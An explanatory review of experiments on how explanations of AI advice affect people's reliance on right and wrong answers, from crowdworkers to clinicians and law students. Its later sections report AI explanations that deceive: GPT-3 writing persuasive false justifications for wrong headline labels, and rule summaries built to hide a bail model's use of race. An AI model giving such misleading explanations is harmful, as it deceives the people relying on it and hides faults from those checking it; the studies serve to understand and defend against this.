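False trust, the measure in the paper's title, is the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, and it followed the same pattern. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47.3% to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which is probably right, since people who can't judge an answer are close to guessing. Still, every kind of explanation helped somewhat by this measure.

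None of these differences is well established. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is roughly 14 points, and the five displays could rank differently in another sample of this size. The results section contains no significance tests.

Participants' sense of whether a reasoning trace had helped them was a poor guide. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so confusion was a useful warning. A trace that reads smoothly may remove that warning.

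Other evidence on two-sided explanations is mixed. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words for both sides of a review. In a pilot study, this seemed to cause less over-reliance than highlighting one side, but average accuracy did not differ significantly in the main experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions on which a language model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

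Xu and colleagues found no sign that showing people a second answer with explanations made them perform worse when the model was wrong. But they compared this with no help at all, so the second answer may have helped more than the explanations did, since a person who sees two candidate answers at least knows that the first is open to doubt.

### Sources and evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used factual questions, whose answers people can look up. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People also thought answers with explanations were better, and asked fewer follow-up questions. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation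 was noticeably inconsistent.

Blanchard and colleagues interpret this much as Vasconcelos and colleagues would. A source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. An inconsistency takes almost no effort to notice and gives people a reason to think the answer is wrong.

The interpretation has a weakness, because few people used the sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in what appears to be the same experiment clicked on any of the cited sources only 22% to 28% of the time. They may have responded more to the names of the sources than to their contents. The researchers had also vetted the sources for accuracy, so a chatbot that cites a respectable page with no bearing on its answer could have a quite different effect.

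Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw a claim, such as one about whether windmills ever generate as much energy as it takes to build them, with a language model's verdict and how certain the model was. Two documents containing the evidence were one click away on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation.

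| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the model's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that an explanation's effect depended on whether the verdict was right. For wrong verdicts, the groups' acceptance rates were in the order one would expect if arguments for an answer encourage over-reliance and doubts discourage it.

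In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who had explanations seem to have relied on them in place of some of the evidence, but they did not accept detectably more wrong verdicts.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may prevent explanations from causing over-reliance. This is reasonable, but the experiment cannot confirm it because every group had the evidence. The researchers had also changed the task after people in early trials read the documents and ignored the AI. In the final version, participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research without knowing the right answer, which made wrong verdicts easier to reject than in the other experiments.

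### The average effect and what it conceals

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find little benefit from explanations on average. In one cited by Mishra and colleagues, people did better with an AI's help than without it, but no better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. A larger one, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), appears to be the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues also cite. It found that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

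The larger analysis measures the value of people and AI working together, so it doesn't estimate what explanations add. Even the first result doesn't show that explanations have no effect, because opposite changes on right and wrong answers can cancel out, as they did on the beer reviews. Benefits in some tasks can also cancel out harm in others.

The experiments suggest that over-reliance rises when an explanation supports the AI's answer and gives people no easy way to test it, as with the highlighted beer reviews, the LSAT arguments and the explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Over-reliance fell when people could use the explanation as a check, as in the mazes, or when the explanation exposed a contradiction. It did not change detectably when the evidence was already on the screen. The used-car result falls between these cases, because explanations helped people follow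 correct advice without clearly making them miss more errors. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that found the same pattern with explanations showing the importance of each input.

These conditions are partly guesswork, since the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI error rates. The role of checking is especially uncertain. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to verify it. A fall in over-reliance could mean that people checked more, or only that they were more suspicious of everything the AI told them.

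People must also know enough to recognise a mistake when they look for one. In Xu and colleagues' baseline data, participants working without help were right and the language model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the other questions the model got wrong, participants were also wrong, so an explanation that only made them suspicious would not have given them the right answer.

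## Clinicians and other experts given wrong advice with an explanation

Doctors can often recognise mistakes that a crowdworker would miss, so an explanation should be more likely to expose wrong advice in a hospital than in most experiments with lay people. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make its logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind an output. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study that tested this idea directly, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

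### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The survey described nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians reviewed each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases included no model output, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six included a model's ratings, three from a standard model with reasonable accuracy and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the ratings.

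One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, while the standard model's highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. In one example from the University of Michigan, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlights lay outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

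Unaided, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed that figure as follows:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps therefore gave no detectable protection, but there is no sign that they increased the harm, and the interval excludes an increase of more than about three points. It does not exclude a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be well over half of the decline in performance that the biased models caused.

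Without heatmaps, the biased models did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good, so a hospital would gain on average only if fewer than about one in five predictions came from a model as biased as these.

It is surprising that the heatmaps did not help more, because a highlight on the spine, unlike the highlighted words in the beer reviews, gives a doctor a reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. But the doctor has to work out that the model relied on something other than the lungs, and the heatmap does not show that this was age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians may also have noticed the odd highlights and blamed the heatmap, as several experts in the Titanic exercise blamed SHAP for faults in the data or model. The experiment measured diagnoses, so it does not show how often clinicians misunderstood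 the highlights or blamed the heatmap.

### Wrong recommendations for antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. They told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that nobody would form a general opinion of any one model's accuracy.

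Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 drugs for each patient. A clinician's choice scored 1 if the experts considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third group came with four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest came with relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

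Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice. With advice, they scored:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations clearly made choices worse. Jacobs and colleagues also report that explanations based on the patient's history lowered accuracy when the recommendation was wrong, but their significant result compares accuracy in that condition, 0.262, with 0.357, the score without any advice. That difference includes the harm done by the wrong recommendation itself. The effect of adding the explanation is the difference between 0.262 and 0.298, the score for wrong recommendations without an explanation. If the two averages are treated as independent, the published intervals imply an effect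 between 0.10 worse and 0.03 better. The explanation may have made wrong advice more harmful, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and the prescribing rules were associated with a slightly higher score.

Clinicians could easily avoid the wrong drug because the screen listed five options. In the cases with wrong advice, the researchers changed only the first option, so the other four were still reasonable. Advice without any reasonable alternatives might do more harm.

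The clinicians were about as confident with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with right advice (3.65) or no advice (3.67), so their confidence did not help identify their mistakes. Those more familiar with machine learning were slightly more confident in their choices (a correlation of 0.13) but slightly less accurate (−0.19). They also found the recommendations more helpful, yet followed them less. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not at all familiar with it.

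This looks like overconfidence combined with under-reliance, since two thirds of the recommendations were right. However, a person choosing at random among 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of these participants may not have been paying attention. Jacobs and colleagues recruited people through social media over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card. One in five claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for a sample of mostly psychiatrists.

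### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) examines how doctors choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, one of many medical decisions with no agreed right answer. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a simple display of the variables that mattered most.

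The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. For vasopressors, the shift was the same in both conditions. Overall, then, the explanation had no detectable effect on how closely doctors followed the AI. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the suggestion alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to it, or that the explanation was too basic to convince anyone. Some doctors complained that the variables it listed made no physiological sense. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the experiment did not test how explanations affect doctors' responses to dangerous suggestions.

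In the follow-up, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a bedside monitor and a nurse played by one of the researchers. The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They prescribed doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation on the same screen, and could then change their doses.

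Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. The software counted each brief pause of the eyes as a look. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The explanations got an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Physicians seem to have noticed that a dose was strange without studying the explanations much more closely to find out why.

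Every physician saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have prescribed differently without them. Attention is also an imperfect measure, because a person can understand a bar chart at a glance. The physicians' own opinions were no better a guide. They rated the explanations as useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. In the 2023 experiment, doctors' ratings of usefulness also did not predict how closely they followed explained advice.

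*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a similar simulation with unsafe recommendations. Physicians changed a prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. Physicians whose first dose was furthest from the average were not detectably more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so it is hard to identify in advance who most needs protection.

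### Radiologists and other readers of scans

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, came closest to repeating Jabbour's test with specialists. They had 92 radiologists each classify both breasts in 15 sets of mammograms on a five-point scale of suspicion. The researchers made eight of the 30 AI suggestions wrong, six by one point and two by two points. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half were too low. In the part of the study that compared explanations, one group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a display of case attributes such as the shape and density of a mass.

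The radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions, and the explanations had little effect on this. In another part of the study, where everyone could open the explanations, videos warning about AI's limitations did not overcome the influence of wrong suggestions either. Unlike Jabbour's heatmaps, these were drawn by a senior radiologist, who marked the areas most likely to be considered pathological. Because these imitation explanations did not come from a faulty model, they were unlikely to expose one.

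In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. Local explanations directed them to one area of the image, while global explanations gave more general reasoning with similar images from earlier examinations. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected diagnostic performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of the effect. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, senior author Paul Yi warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer. Asking people whether an explanation influenced them will not reveal the problem if they did not notice the influence.

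Other experiments on scans compared explained and unexplained advice without deliberately adding errors to the advice. The result most favourable to explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with an unexplained AI and 83.8% with an explained one, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

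Both groups in that experiment had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If this is the share of X-rays with lesions that radiologists identified, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The two figures would then imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of clear X-rays without explanations and 23% with them. Fewer false alarms benefit patients, but this would not mean that explanations helped radiologists find more lesions.

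Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), reports that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the map, 31% were wrong.

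A rough calculation suggests that such changes were rare. With 35 people reading 25 scans each, a gain of 0.8 points is about seven readings out of 875. If every change either corrected an error or introduced one, about 18 changes would produce both figures, with roughly 12 corrections and six new errors.

Explanations also made no significant difference in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a simulated study of lung nodules. After seeing the AI's output, radiologists revised the nodules they had marked in 27 of 140 assessments. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82 assessments and rose in 75 of them, but the study gives no reason to attribute this rise to explanations.

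The same caution applies to an emergency department deployment that Ud Din and colleagues describe. Forty-five physicians saw an AI's predictions and heatmaps for possible COVID-19 pneumonia during routine care and did not change their diagnoses. People who ignore advice avoid its mistakes but get no benefit when it is right.

### Explanations that match what experts expect

Any faults that researchers planted in the studies above were in the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of faults in the explanation. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommended dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared each chosen dose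 with the dose recommended by a panel of three specialists.

| | Alone | With recommended dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation raised average confidence as much as adding the recommended dose had, or slightly more. Error also fell further, but the change was not statistically significant. It may have come partly from practice, since clinicians always saw the explained version last and had already seen the same patients twice.

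For ten other cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that the variables had the wrong contributions attached, and specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made sense. The recommended dose still came from the same model, and nobody told the clinicians about the shuffling. The benefit of the explanations weakened and sometimes reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

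This result doesn't establish that bad explanations lead doctors to bad doses, because the researchers measured benefit with an index that combines accuracy and confidence. A clinician who gave the same dose but became less sure because the explanation was nonsense would be reacting sensibly, and the index alone doesn't distinguish her from one who gave a worse dose. The study included only eight clinicians and ten cases, so the finding is a reason to run a larger experiment that reports accuracy and confidence separately.

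Ordinary explanations can conflict with medical knowledge. He and colleagues started with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of variables, then added constraints meant to prevent such conflicts. In one case, the original method indicated that a rise in blood sugar after a reduced insulin dose had lowered the model's next recommended dose. The researchers considered this medically wrong, and the constrained version showed the opposite effect. Across 40 cases, the constraints increased the overlap between the variables specialists chose as most important and the ten listed in the explanation from 58.6% to 80.6%.

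These changes make the explanation more plausible, but the researchers did not change the model. If the model lowers the dose for a bad reason, the corrected explanation hides the fault that clinicians need to see, and their higher confidence would be misplaced. If the original explanation method misdescribed the model, the correction may be an improvement. The explanation's agreement with specialists can't show which of these is true.

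The display in the job centres that Wan and colleagues studied also left out information that might have raised doubts. When the model assessed someone's risk of long-term unemployment as high, SHAP listed only the six variables that had raised it most, and when the assessment was low, only those that had lowered it. Counsellors saw variables of both kinds only for medium-risk assessments.

Clinicians seem to trust an AI only slightly more when its reasons match their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the signs of melanoma that clinicians picked with those the AI gave. For images where they agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was 0.087. The overlap would therefore account for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

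*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) is a study of how doctors judge the spread of cancer from scans. Interviewees most trusted the explanations that resembled clinical reasoning. Another kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but did not help them check the AI's overall reasoning. It raised their confidence when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it exposed an error. A familiar explanation may therefore be less useful for catching mistakes than one that can be compared with the scan.

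### Evidence that explanations increase the harm

Only six of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it.

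The review cites two studies in which explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as they did for the crowdworkers judging beer reviews. In one, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's advice on breast cancer, including the location of the tumour. Overall accuracy was lower with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest advice, and trust did not change. The other study had only six clinicians, who became more confident in both wrong and right predictions. These studies are the clearest signs that explanations can make wrong advice more harmful when clinicians receive it, but their samples were much smaller than Jabbour's.

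A third result is harder to interpret because Ud Din and colleagues describe it in two ways in their review. They first write that ten clinicians in a study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025) followed the AI 86% of the time even in deliberately misclassified cases. Elsewhere, they give 86% as the rate at which the clinicians followed the AI's predictions with every kind of explanation. The figure would measure over-reliance only if the first description is correct. Without a rate for unexplained advice, neither description shows that the explanations led the clinicians to follow the AI.

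Both studies that found a benefit came from a group led by Cabitza, which designed its displays to make clinicians compare possibilities. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases, and average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and their trust matched the AI's accuracy better than when they saw the usual single prediction. This fits the finding that lay people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides.

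*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using a language model's advice had the best diagnostic performance when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors use themselves. Showing several possibilities may not be enough to prevent this, because a list does not necessarily give reasons against the first one, and its familiar form may make the advice seem more careful than it is.

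The table separates the effect of adding an explanation from the effect of the advice itself.

| Study and sample | Explanation | Share of wrong advice | Effect of explanation on right cases | Effect of explanation on wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | Half of the AI-assisted cases used a biased model | 1.5 points more accurate | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant |
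| Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians | Items from patient's history | One third | Score 0.397 instead of 0.394 | Score 0.262 instead of 0.298, not significant |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists | Heatmap, with or without case attributes | 27% | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians | Tumour location and confidence | Some cases | More accurate | Less accurate |
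| Nagendran and colleagues (2024), 19 physicians | Four kinds at once | Some scenarios | No comparison without explanations | No comparison without explanations |
| Nagendran and colleagues (2023), 86 doctors | Most important variables | None planted | No added influence on doses overall | Not tested |
| He and colleagues, 8 clinicians | Variables and pairs of variables | None planted; explanations shuffled in 10 cases | Error 0.89 units instead of 1.01 overall, not significant | Not tested |
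| Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency map | Model's own errors | 0.8 points more accurate overall, not significant | Not separated |
| Wan and colleagues, counsellors in six job centres | Six SHAP variables | None planted | Confidence changed with agreement | Not tested |

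## Misleading explanations of biased models

The heatmaps from Jabbour's biased model contained signs of its fault, though clinicians got no clear benefit from them. If an explanation omits the fault, even a skilled reader can't detect it from the explanation. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested how people trained in law respond to such an explanation.

### A bail model that used race and gender

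American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home on bail or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of these decisions and 31 some familiarity. They first asked the students which of 37 variables a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

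The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two variables the students wanted. It was a glass-box model, a short set of if-then rules, and it correctly classified 83% of defendants in the test data. It had separate rules for African American defendants, one of which classed men as risky if they did not pay rent. The researchers also produced three explanations of the model, also sets of rules, that matched its output for at least 97% of defendants.

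In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. The researchers presented all four as explanations of a black box and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender included | Variables students wanted included | Fidelity | Would deploy | Likely group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
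| Model's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% | 11 |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% | 10 |
| Explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% | 10 |
| Explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% | 9 |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last explanation as after seeing its real rules. They do not give the group sizes, so the final column is inferred from the percentages. One student in 11 is 9.1%, and eight in nine is 88.9%, which is 9.8 times as high. The four inferred group sizes add up to 40 rather than 41, but no sizes that add up to 41 would produce all four percentages.

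The factor of 9.8 is imprecise because it depends on one student. If a second student had trusted the model's own rules, the factor would have been 4.9. But a gap between one in 11 and eight in nine would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that including the variables students wanted raised trust further.

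Lakkaraju and Bastani only summarise the reasons students gave for their answers, but say that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The trust rates are consistent with this, since the explanation that included them received almost no trust even though it also included the variables students wanted.

All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still seem to have assumed that the model did not use them, much as data scientists took scrambled plots at face value. But the participants were students, not judges, and they assessed a whole model without deciding any cases, so the experiment can't show how such an explanation would change decisions in court.

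### Why high fidelity is not enough

An explanation without race can still have high fidelity if it uses variables that are closely correlated with race.

Suppose a city has 500 Black and 500 white defendants, and a model classes every Black defendant as risky and every white defendant as safe. In the east of the city live 480 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants. The rule "defendants from the east are risky" does not include race, but it gives the same output as the model for 480 Black and 480 white defendants, so its fidelity is 96%. A reader could discover that the model uses race only by looking at the other 40 people, such as a Black defendant from the west whom the model classes as risky.

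Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching every one of a model's outputs, and use only acceptable variables even though the model relies on one that people consider unacceptable. The proof uses two variables that always have the same value, as if every Black defendant lived in the east and every white defendant in the west. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. For a real model, how closely an explanation can match the outputs without using the unacceptable variable depends on how well the other variables predict that variable.

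The same ambiguity can make a model look as if it uses race when it does not. Rudin raises this objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) found that machine-learning methods predicted COMPAS scores equally well with and without race. This finding undermines ProPublica's argument, but it does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, since other variables could be proxies for race.

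An explanation with 98% fidelity is limited in how much it can hide, because rules without race would treat nearly everyone the same way as the model. In the example, a model that used only addresses would treat most Black defendants just as badly. But with 98.2% fidelity, the explanation and the model still disagree on about 140 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the bail test data, and most of those defendants could belong to one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) simulated admissions decisions in which an explanation's average fidelity was 85% but differed between men and women. A wider gap in fidelity led to a wider gap in the accuracy of the decisions, though the simulation relied on assumptions about how people would respond to poor explanations.

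An explanation with high fidelity in one city may also have lower fidelity when the model is used in another. In a second city where half of each group lived in the east, the address rule would match the race-based model only 50% of the time.

Later work showed that people can make standard explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, hide a model's use of a variable. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review this work in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

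### True information that distracts

An explanation can also mislead people without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 crowdworkers a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

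All participants saw the candidate's details, the prediction, and a note on who had built the model. One group also saw performance figures, and another saw those figures plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. The model was 93.7% accurate, which is worse than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting a pass for every candidate.

People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The groups differed significantly on only one of the four fairness questions, the one about race. Even so, 12 of the 28 people with the plainest display raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

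The law students might have done better, since they rejected a model as soon as they saw race in its rules. But the crowdworkers never saw the rules, and because they saw every candidate's race and gender among many other details, they could easily suppose that the model had weighed all of these details.

### Explanations that are wrong by accident

Post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate even when nobody intends to deceive. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested how inaccurate explanations can be before people stop understanding a model.

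The 200 participants, all with university degrees, looked at jagged curves and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The classification depended on whether one section contained a peak or a valley, but random bumps of similar size made that section hard to find. A heatmap showed participants where to look, and the researchers shifted it so that it covered all or only part of the section, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

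| Overlap with the right section | Predictions correct | Described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance. At 70% overlap, people predicted little better than guessing, and moving the heatmap further made no meaningful difference.

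Participants' sense of understanding fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two groups with the worst heatmaps. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

That last result is weaker evidence for the two groups with the worst heatmaps. If everyone in a group guessed, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points. These two groups had standard deviations of about 13, so there was little real difference in skill for the ratings to reflect. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence, because some of its members predicted well, yet most of the correlations were close to zero.

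Even a fully correct heatmap did not ensure that people understood the AI. Of the 23 people in that group who got at least 80% of their predictions right, nine described the wrong pattern. Some may have struggled to put what they had learned into words. Others may have had a mental model with high fidelity but low faithfulness, so they predicted correctly for the wrong reasons.

The experiment used no real model, and tools such as SHAP can fail in ways other than producing a shifted heatmap. Every group also received an explanation, so the results can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

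### False explanations from a language model

A language model that gives a wrong answer can also give reasons for it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 Americans rate how true 20 news headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants then saw an AI's label, "true" or "false", and could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, which GPT-3 had generated by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because".

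| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation for it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong labels more persuasive, but most of the harm came from the labels themselves. Danry and colleagues also found that explanations of wrong labels changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that the wrong labels left more room for change. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a false one.

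People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation's logic was flawed, meaning that it would not have proved the label even if the explanation had been true. The researchers detected no such effect for true headlines.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely than others to believe false headlines after reading a false explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

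It can also be hard to tell which explanations are deceptive. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included trivia. One of its examples treats the statement "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange. The headlines may contain no such mistakes, but the example shows that even researchers who check the facts can accept a plausible falsehood.

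These explanations gave reasons to believe a claim about the world rather than describing how the model worked. In the bail experiment, the reader needed to know which variables the model used, whereas a reader of headlines needs to know whether the headline is true and can look for evidence elsewhere.

### How to find out whether a model uses race

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the bail model with an interactive tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that such a tool can reveal what a single explanation leaves out, if the user thinks to ask about race.

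A more direct test is to change a defendant's recorded race, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. If the output changes, the model uses race. The bail model's output would change for many defendants. But the test has to cover a wide range of people. The bail model's rules used gender only for African American defendants, so an auditor who changed the gender of a few white defendants would not detect that the model used gender.

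The test also requires access to the model. ProPublica had people's COMPAS scores but could not run COMPAS on altered records.

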